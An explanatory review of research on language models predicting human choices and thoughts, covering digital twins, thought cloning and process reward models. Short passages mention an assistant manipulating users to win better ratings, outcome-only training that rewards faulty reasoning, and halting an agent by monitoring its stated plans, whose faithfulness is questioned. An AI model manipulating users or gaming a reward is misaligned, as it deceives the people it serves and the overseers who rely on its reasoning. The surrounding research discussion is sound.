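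The researchers tested three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) and scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of the participants' responses. They then calculated an effect size, Cohen's d, for each experiment and averaged it over all the experiments. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores are spread:

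d = (average score of the post-trained model − average score of the base model) / standard deviation of the scores.

If the base model's scores average 0.60 in an experiment, the post-trained model's average 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.20, then d = 0.1. Lower scores are better, so a positive d means post-training made the predictions worse.

| Type of post-training | What it is meant to teach | Average d |
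|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Following users' requests | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | Reaching correct answers in written steps | 0.14 |
| Vision training | Processing images as well as text | 0.07 |

These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than one from the base model 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result is still convincing because the effect is in the same direction across model families, sizes and types of training.

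The lack of a chat template does not explain the result either. Assistants normally receive text in this template, which marks where each message begins and ends, but the main comparison left it out. When Binz and colleagues added the template, the assistants' predictions got worse.

The gap for instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a wider gap doesn't by itself mean that new assistants are less human-like than old ones. The best predictor was an older base model, Qwen2.5-72B, but the newest Qwen generations have no base models of that size to compare it with.

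### Why training for correct answers removes human errors

A base model learns from text that people wrote, including their mistakes. Suppose 60% of people give a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle and 40% give the right one. A base model that has learned these frequencies gets an average score of 0.67 for predicting people's answers, where lower is better. Reasoning training then rewards only the right answer, until the model gives it a probability of 0.95. The model is now much better at the puzzle, but its average score on the same people's answers has risen to 1.82, so it predicts them much less accurately.

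Post-training might also do harm simply by making models more deterministic. Overconfidence worsens a model's score even when its most probable response is the one people give most often. But if that were the only change, the most probable response would stay the same, and the model would predict people's choices correctly as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that, on experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models predicted correctly less often than base models, so greater determinism can't be the whole explanation. In the puzzle, the base model's most probable answer matches 60% of people's answers, and the trained model's matches only 40%.

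The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and language. This may be because training for correct answers overwrites the mental shortcuts a model has learned from people, and training for helpfulness makes its language less like ordinary human language. Binz and colleagues did not test these explanations directly, and the explanations fit vision training less well, since it is meant to add a new kind of input.

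Centaur is evidence that a base model can be trained further without this loss. On Psych-201 experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true value probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.48. Centaur's training raised the probability of whatever people did, whether or not it was correct. Reinforcement learning, a common way to teach models correct answers, can also be used to match people's behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes how Zhu and colleagues used it to train a model on people's choices between gambles. Nobody has yet shown how to get a good assistant and a good model of people from the same training, which Binz and colleagues leave to future work.

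### Describing the participant

All these scores measure how well a model predicts participants about whom it has no background information. Persona prompting, a popular way to make a model imitate a particular person, places a description of that person before the task. Binz and colleagues wrote the descriptions as short interviews covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The benefit ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, which is practically zero. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

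One likely reason is that the transcript already contained the participant's earlier choices. After thirty rounds with two slot machines, a player's record is probably a better guide to their next choice than their nationality is. The model was also given only a few facts about each person, and other researchers have tried supplying far more.

### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 people chosen to resemble the US population. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life story and their views on social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's whole transcript, a new question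 and an instruction to imitate them. The model had no extra training.

The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they answered them again, because an agent can hardly be expected to predict someone better than they repeat themselves. Park and colleagues therefore calculated

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / participant's own consistency.

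The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the ratio of these two numbers, not the share of answers the agents matched.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) questions what 85% should be compared with. Random guessing would match 27% of answers, but a model can do much better just by knowing which answers are common. If 55% of people gave the most common answer to a typical question, an agent that always chose it would have a normalised accuracy of 0.68. Agents given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology are a fairer comparison. They scored 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14.

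In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a rewritten version of the study, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, simulating the participants.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on participants' responses and given both | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

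In 2024 the researchers concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys, but in the new results, agents built from survey answers alone did as well as those built from interviews.

They also found that interviewees answer about one in ten of the survey questions outright, and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An agent can get such answers right by looking up or deducing facts, without reproducing anything about how the person thinks. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each two-hour interview's transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

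Deduction of this kind did not help with economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with demographic facts missed the participant's choice by 0.27 on average, and agents with both interviews and surveys missed it by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, however much information about the person the researchers gave them. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but mostly by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

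### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one real person so that it can answer new questions as they would. Companies already sell simulated respondents for market research. One of them, Simile, builds on Park and colleagues' work and raised $100 million in February 2026.

The broadest test so far is much less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a public dataset in which each person had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

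They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

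| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Compared with demographic facts, the full data improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, each off by one. Twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but leaves each answer off by one. Even the improved correlation is weak, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

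The twins also differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Their answers also showed more knowledge and more rational choices than those of their human counterparts.

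The default effect is people's tendency to stay with an option chosen for them in advance. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published version of the study but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text included descriptions of the classic result. Tests that use famous experiments can therefore make a twin appear to share a human bias when the model is only repeating what psychologists have written about it.

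Newer models did no better than GPT-4.1, and Centaur did worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that Centaur's older base model or their own formatting may explain its worse performance.

### What separates the good results from the bad

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found, and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Both measures rose as the twins received more of the person's answers, though by less and less. When the twins had all the available information, raw past answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person. Having the model reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

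The main difference between the two studies seems to be how closely the new questions resembled the information already supplied about each person. It can't be the amount of information, because Peng and colleagues also supplied hundreds of answers per person. The German questions came from the same survey as the data behind the twins, and Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the General Social Survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked people to do new things. The contrast also appears within Park and colleagues' study, where the same interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in games.

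Survey answers often report lasting facts and opinions, whereas a choice in a learning experiment depends heavily on the last few trials. Park and colleagues' success with surveys is therefore not evidence that interviews would help predict choices in experiments. Binz and colleagues did not rule this out with Psych-201, because they gave their models short profiles, not two-hour interviews, when asking for trial-by-trial choices. Testing whether interviews help would require long interviews with people who then take part in experiments like those in Psych-201.

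### Matching a group or matching a person

Many uses of simulated people, such as forecasting the response to a policy, require the group to be realistic but don't require each individual to be predicted correctly. The two aims can conflict. Suppose 70% of people with a certain background would answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes for them matches 70% of individuals, but its simulated population is unanimous. A model that answers yes at random 70% of the time reproduces the 70/30 split on average, but matches only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

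Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran into this conflict in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments, in which different participants read different versions of a text before answering questions. They trained models called Socrates on these data to predict a person's answer from their demographic details, the version they read and the question.

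To compare groups, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted answers would have to shift along the scale to match the real ones. For 40 studies that were not in the training data, ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion parameters reduced this distance from 0.205 to 0.151. Before fine-tuning, the model did no better than spreading the answers evenly over the scale (0.203), and the researchers estimated that random variation in the human data alone accounts for 0.125. But fine-tuning also lowered accuracy for individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%. Another method, which trained the model to prefer a person's own answer to the answer of someone with different demographics, raised accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance only to 0.181.

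*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks, and found the same split. Centaur ranked 2nd at matching groups of people but 18th on individual-level tasks, where Claude Opus 5 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. The spread of Centaur's answers was 93% of the human spread, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models.

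The success of these two post-trained models doesn't necessarily contradict the Psych-201 study. Huang and colleagues scored the answers a model gave rather than the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which favours models that stick to typical answers. The individual ranking also included tests of strategy and knowledge, such as questions from an economics contest, where Centaur got 38% right and the best models 96%. The comparison left out the base versions of the leading models, which might have predicted people even better.

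Two other projects train on different kinds of human data. *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned open models on personality questionnaires, six economic games and summaries of behavioural research. The models predict what people will do and infer a person's characteristics from other information about them. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a model trained on users' data from online platforms to model particular individuals. Its uses include writing a profile of someone, explaining their behaviour and imitating their writing.

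Training on broader data may ease the conflict between predicting groups and predicting individuals without removing it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two general models on 649,394 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers. The models' match to groups improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

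## Training on the steps behind an action: procedure cloning and thought cloning

A record of people's choices leaves out the steps that led to them, so a model like Centaur learns whatever process predicts the choices accurately. If the training data included the steps, a model could learn to reproduce them before it acts. Researchers have tried this mainly with demonstrations from programs, because a program can save its intermediate results. Getting a similar record from a person is much harder, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether it is possible.

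### Copying a search through a maze

Behavioural cloning trains a model on pairs of situations and actions. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, pointed out that this often discards useful information. Many demonstrators in robotics and games are programs that search or plan, and engineers can save the intermediate states such a program computes before each action. In procedure cloning, the model learns to generate these states and then the action. After training, it receives only the situation, so it has to generate the intermediate states itself.

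The simplest example in the procedure cloning paper is a maze where the demonstrator is a breadth-first search program. The program explores every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, recording the move that took it into each cell. Once it reaches the goal, it follows the path back to the start and marks each cell with the move that leads to the next cell towards the goal. The mark on the starting cell is the move to make.

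The example maze has two rows of three cells. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right, and a wall fills the top middle cell. The table shows what the program has recorded at each stage, with U for up and R for right. A plain letter is the move that took the search into a cell, and a letter in brackets is the move to make from that cell.

| Snapshot | Top left | Start | Bottom middle | Bottom right | Goal |
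|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | – | – | – | – | – |
| x₁ | U | – | R | – | – |
| x₂ | U | – | R | R | – |
| x₃ | U | – | R | R | U |
| x₄ | U | – | R | (U) | U |
| x₅ | U | – | (R) | (U) | U |
| x₆ | U | (R) | (R) | (U) | U |

The top left cell is a dead end. In the last snapshot the starting cell holds an R, so the agent moves right. Behavioural cloning would learn only from the picture of the maze and the move "right", not from the rest of the table.

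Procedure cloning trains the model to give a high probability to the whole sequence. For a maze s, snapshots x₁ to x_L and an action a, this joint probability is

p(x, a | s) = p(x₁ | s) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x_{L−1}) × p(a | x_L),

and the loss is its negative logarithm,

−ln p(x₁ | s) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(x_L | x_{L−1}) − ln p(a | x_L).

Here each snapshot depends only on the one before it. In tasks where a snapshot doesn't capture everything the program tracks, each step can depend on the situation and all the earlier steps. The loss becomes the ordinary behavioural cloning loss if the snapshot terms are removed and the action is predicted directly from s.

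If the model gives each of the seven factors in the small maze a probability of 0.99, the joint probability is 0.99⁷ = 0.93 and the loss is 0.07. Long procedures are harder because the model builds each snapshot on its own previous one, so errors also compound within a single decision. If it gets 99% of snapshots right, it will complete 100 without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained models on between 5 and 40 mazes and tested them on ten new layouts. They report 100% accuracy for procedure cloning on the new mazes, whereas behavioural cloning never reached the goal in the larger ones (32 by 32 cells). The behavioural clone solved nearly all of its training mazes, so its network was large enough for the task, but it had not learned how to solve new ones. The right move depends on the layout of the entire maze, but each step of the search follows a simple local rule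 that is the same in every maze (an open cell next to an explored cell becomes explored). A single maze contains many examples of this rule.

Another comparison shows that the model has to compute its action from the steps, not just learn to predict them. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict the search results as well as the action, without using those results to compute the action. This network learned from the same information as the procedure clone, but it did better than plain cloning only in the smaller mazes.

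The gain was smaller in a simulated task where two robot arms sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. A hand-written program provided the demonstrations, and the recorded step was the point it was aiming for, either the centre of the pile or a bowl. Procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

In a set of simple video games, the demonstrator chose each move after simulating 500 possible continuations. Recording the whole search would have been difficult, so the researchers saved only the best line of play it found, as a picture of the position 15 moves ahead followed by the moves leading there in reverse order. The model trained on these records outperformed the behavioural clones when the researchers made the games harder or less predictable, although it had learned to produce the result of a search without carrying one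 out.

The main disadvantage of procedure cloning is that it needs more computation. A behavioural clone runs its network once per move, while the procedure clone in the small maze must produce six snapshots before it moves. If it never produces a finished snapshot, it stops at a time limit and moves at random. Engineers also have to decide for each task which of the program's intermediate results to record, and Yang and colleagues expect this to take some trial and error.

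The maze model comes closer than Maia or Centaur to reproducing its demonstrator's process, because its intermediate states match those of the search and its action follows from them. However, the demonstrator was a program that explores in all directions at once, which is not much like how a person looks for a way through a maze.

### Thoughts in words

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) represented the steps as English sentences. They used BabyAI, a simulated world of nine rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. The agent gets a mission in words, such as putting a key next to the blue ball, and sees only the 49 squares in front of it. BabyAI includes a program that can solve any mission. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate this program's internal state at each moment into a sentence such as "open red door to explore", and collected a million demonstrations.

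Their agent has two components. The thought generator writes a sentence based on the mission, what the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts. The action generator then chooses an action based on the mission, what the agent has seen and the new thought. At each moment the loss is

−α × ln p(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − ln p(action | mission, observations, thought),

and training reduces the total over the whole demonstration. The constant α sets the importance of the thoughts, and Hu and Clune used α = 2. If the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the recorded sentence and 0.8 to the recorded action, the loss is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.61.

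| Training | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning with a larger network and twice as many demonstrations | 92.7% |
| The two-component network, trained on actions only | 65.5% |
| Thought cloning | 96.2% |

The larger network had about as many parameters as the thought-cloning agent, so neither size nor the number of demonstrations explains the improvement. Thought cloning's lead over behavioural cloning grew as the missions became longer and more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent completed nearly all of the hardest missions. Most of its failures therefore came from bad plans rather than poor execution.

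An early version of the thought cloning agent had the same weakness as ALVINN. During training, the action generator always received the correct thought from the demonstration, so the agent never practised recovering from a wrong one. In one test it decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and was still trying at step 2,880, when time ran out. Hu and Clune could see the problem because they could read the agent's thoughts. They fixed it by gradually replacing the recorded thoughts with the agent's own during training.

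Readable thoughts also make it possible to stop the agent before it acts. Hu and Clune's method, Precrime Intervention, halts the agent when its thought states a forbidden plan. They tested three prohibitions: touching anything red, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. The method eliminated almost all the forbidden actions. It required no retraining, so an operator could change the rules at any time.

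These conditions were favourable because the thoughts followed a few fixed patterns, which makes a forbidden plan easy to detect, and the demonstrations gave the agent no reason to write one thing and do another. The agent nearly always announced actions such as opening a door, but the design did not force it to, because the action generator also receives the mission and the view of the room. Language models that write freely are a harder case, and researchers have developed separate tests of whether their written reasoning is faithful.

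The paper's subtitle refers to imitating human thinking, but the sentences in the experiment were generated by a program, as were the snapshots of the maze. The two studies show that learning a demonstrator's steps can help a model handle new situations, but they do not show whether this works with human steps. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos in which people talk while playing games, after filtering out remarks such as requests to subscribe. Yang and colleagues suggest asking human demonstrators to explain the thinking behind their decisions. Both proposals depend on people being able to report that thinking.

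### Can people report their own steps?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often can't accurately report the thinking behind their behaviour. In one experiment they review, people afraid of snakes watched slides of snakes, mixed with slides of the word "shock" that preceded an electric shock. They heard a sound they believed was their own heartbeat, which sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound was meaningless. The usual explanation is that they had concluded from the steady heartbeat that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when the researchers asked how afraid of snakes they were, their answers showed no sign of this conclusion.

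In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion shifted towards the essay's position. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would be a plausible cause, using general beliefs about why people do things, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. The explanation is correct if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A model trained on such explanations would learn which reasons people find convincing, but might learn little about how they decide.

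Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking the wrong questions. They theorised that people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Someone working out 47 × 36 on paper can say the digits as they write and carry them. If researchers ask about something a person never attended to, such as the cause of a change in mood, the person has to infer an answer.

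The theory implies that researchers should ask people to think aloud during the task, because memories of the steps fade quickly. They should ask for the thoughts themselves, not for reasons or general descriptions. Saying aloud a thought that is already in words changes little, but describing an image takes extra work, and selecting or explaining thoughts may change how the person does the task. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) supports the advice about timing. It found that reports people gave while making decisions contained more material, and revealed more of the steps, than reports they gave afterwards.

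Ericsson and Simon treat a report as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like a reaction time, and do not assume that it is true. If someone says yes when asked whether they used subgoals, this is weak evidence that they did, because they could easily say so without remembering any. Naming a particular subgoal that fits the problem and their other behaviour is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to see how they could do this without having used it.

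The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people are often wrong about the causes of their behaviour, and Nisbett and Wilson's examples mostly involve causes, not passing thoughts. Even an ideal think-aloud report contains only the thoughts that came to mind, not what brought them there. Ericsson and Simon also note that with practice a process becomes automatic and leaves few intermediate steps to report. An experienced driver, for example, would have very little to report while correcting the steering.

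### Recordings of people thinking aloud

Think-aloud studies used to have very few participants, since researchers had to transcribe and analyse every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues automated this work in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24. Players combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For example, a solution for 1, 3, 4 and 6 is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4).

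Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the person had tried, in order. Two of the researchers also made graphs by hand for 50 games, which took each of them over eight hours on average. At that rate, the 4,947 usable games would have taken 816 hours. The language model took less than two hours and cost $74. Its graphs agreed with the researchers' somewhat less than the two researchers' graphs agreed with each other.

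Unlike people's answers alone, the graphs can show why people failed. Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others. In 47% of the failures on division problems, the player had never tried dividing.

Thinking aloud seems to have slowed people down without changing which problems they found hard. People who thought aloud took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for those who played silently. They solved 49% of the problems instead of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing data is a bigger problem, since about a fifth of the original 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the game. A graph also can't represent a thought such as "there has to be some multiplication here".

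These graphs resemble the snapshots of the maze search, so they could in principle serve as training data for procedure cloning. Wurgaft and colleagues used them only to study the players.

A language model could be used to write the missing thoughts. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well this works by giving a model a student's previous remarks and comparing its continuation with what the student said next. The model was too coherent, verbose and confident, so thoughts written this way would lack some of the hesitation and confusion that a model of human thinking should reproduce.

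Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 participants thinking aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote short programs that might explain the choices, tested them and tried to improve on the best one. In one condition the model received only the person's choices, and in the other it also received their spoken thoughts.

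Including the thoughts made the programs significantly better on average at predicting choices that the language model had not seen, though predictions improved for only 59.7% of the participants. It also changed the type of the best program for 69.4% of them. Many of the programs based on choices alone calculated a value for each gamble and compared the two directly. With the thoughts included, more programs first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

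This suggests that spoken thoughts can help choose between explanations that fit the same choices. The 69.4% figure is hard to interpret because the search for programs involves chance, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches based on the same person's choices would produce different types. The prediction result is also based on only ten choices per person, and the researchers used those same ten choices both to select the best program and to score it.

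The researchers included the recordings in the language model's input but did not train its parameters on them. None of these studies has therefore trained a model on human thoughts as Hu and Clune trained one on thoughts generated by a program.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts people's choices

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without recorded thoughts. The model writes its own reasoning, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to accurate predictions of what people choose. The data give the percentage of people who chose each option in more than 14,000 pairs of gambles. In one pair, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%. Option B pays $31.70 on average, but the certain payment may attract cautious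 people.

The instructions ask the model to act as a psychological theorist, reason step by step and then estimate the percentages. The main part of its reward is

1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|,

with a smaller bonus for the correct format. The model makes twelve attempts at each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that 71% of people chose B and that three attempts predict 60%, 70% and 80%. Their rewards are 0.89, 0.99 and 0.91, with an average of 0.93, so training reinforces the second attempt and discourages the others. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, unlike in methods that reward each step.

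On new problems, the mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148, so the typical error (its square root) fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning reached 0.0144, and Centaur's version of it reached 0.0155. The differences between the three are within the range of chance, so the reasoning added no accuracy. It also used far more computing, 80 hours on four graphics processors compared with about five hours on one older processor for either kind of fine-tuning.

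The method adds a written explanation, so it matters whether the predictions depend on that explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested this by swapping reasoning between the versions of the model from before and after training. They removed the final percentages from each version's reasoning, gave the rest to the other version and had it complete the answer.

| Model making the prediction | Error with its own reasoning | Error with the other's reasoning |
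|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The trained model was no better than the untrained one when given the old reasoning, and the untrained model showed most of the trained model's improvement when given the new reasoning. Reasoning from the two fine-tuned models, which had not been trained to write reasoning, did not help the untrained model in this way.

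The test is good evidence that the predictions depend on the text, but it doesn't show which parts matter. The researchers removed only the final percentages, so the remaining reasoning often still ended with a judgement about which option most people will prefer. The predictions could depend largely on that judgement, whatever came before it.

A further experiment suggests caution about the model's explanations, because they gave a misleading idea of the rule behind the choices it predicted. Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with artificial choices that always favoured the less complex gamble, meaning the one with fewer possible outcomes. The model learned to predict these choices with an average reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Complexity came up more often in its reasoning as training went on, but rose only from about 16th to 6th place among the factors mentioned. The researchers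 think the other factors stayed in the text because the instructions still described the task as predicting human choices.

This weakens a conclusion that Zhu and colleagues draw from the human data. The model trained on real choices most often mentions average winnings and dislike of risk in its reasoning, so they suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. But these frequent mentions may partly reflect text about gambling in the language model's original training data. Zhu and colleagues doubt that training on choices could yield a theory that was missing from that data. A smaller model that failed to calculate average winnings had a much larger error after the same training (0.0526), although ordinary fine-tuning worked well for it.

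Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, compared the reasoning from before and after training, without seeing the predictions. They judged the trained model's version more reasonable 61.5% of the time. This measures how plausible an explanation seems, and Nisbett and Wilson gave evidence that plausible explanations can be wrong.

The model also reasons as an observer of other people. It gives reasons why some would take the certain $27 and others would gamble, then estimates how many would choose each. A participant only has to decide what to do, and may never calculate an average or think about what others would choose. Xie and colleagues recorded what people said while making this kind of decision. Researchers could compare the model's reasoning with those recordings, but neither study did.

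## Grading each reasoning step: PRM800K and later process reward models

Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict choices between gambles by rewarding only its final prediction. Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems have tried grading every step of the reasoning. In experiments at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, this led to sounder reasoning and, with enough labels, more correct answers. But in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without grading its steps, and theorists disagree about how much such grading should help.

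### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based supervision on a language task. It counted reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. For example, one problem asked how many face masks someone uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A language model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

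They took their problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and reported two error rates. The final-answer error is the percentage of problems the model answered wrongly. The reasoning error is the percentage of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

The researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome supervision, they had the model write many solutions to each problem, used a program to keep those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them, repeating this for several rounds. The model therefore learned from its own reasoning, even when that reasoning was unsound, as long as the final answer was right. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. People wrote these solutions for others to read, so they don't record what anyone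 thought while solving the problem.

In the tests, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Two ways to choose between them are a majority vote on the final answer and a reward model, which is a second language model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. To train the process reward model, the researchers asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

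| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

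Outcome supervision produced nearly as many right answers but considerably more faulty reasoning. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

The outcome reward model, trained only on final-answer labels, reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the process reward model. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics, because in other domains bad steps can help a model get a high score. For instance, an assistant may get better ratings from its users by manipulating them.

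### 800,000 labels

Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 at OpenAI and released them as the PRM800K dataset. Their problems came from MATH and were much harder than Uesato's. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a correct one whose calculations are too hard to check. The labellers knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to favour one way of solving the problem.

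A reward model learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake. The researchers therefore mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model must have missed a mistake in each one. They retrained the reward model on the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. For nearly all the solutions, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. In a later test with simulated labellers, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random did.

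The process reward model is a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to predict the labeller's verdict after each step. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the verdicts, as Centaur's training did for people's choices in experiments.

To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, counting neutral steps as correct:

score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

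Multiplying step scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 gives a solution a score of 0.34. A solution with three steps at 0.9 gets 0.73, so it ranks higher even though the first solution contains the best single step. The product slightly favours short solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 give 0.54, while five less certain steps at 0.9 give 0.59. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this and worked almost as well.

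In the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new MATH problems. The process reward model picked one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. It beat majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The researchers also tested the three methods on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

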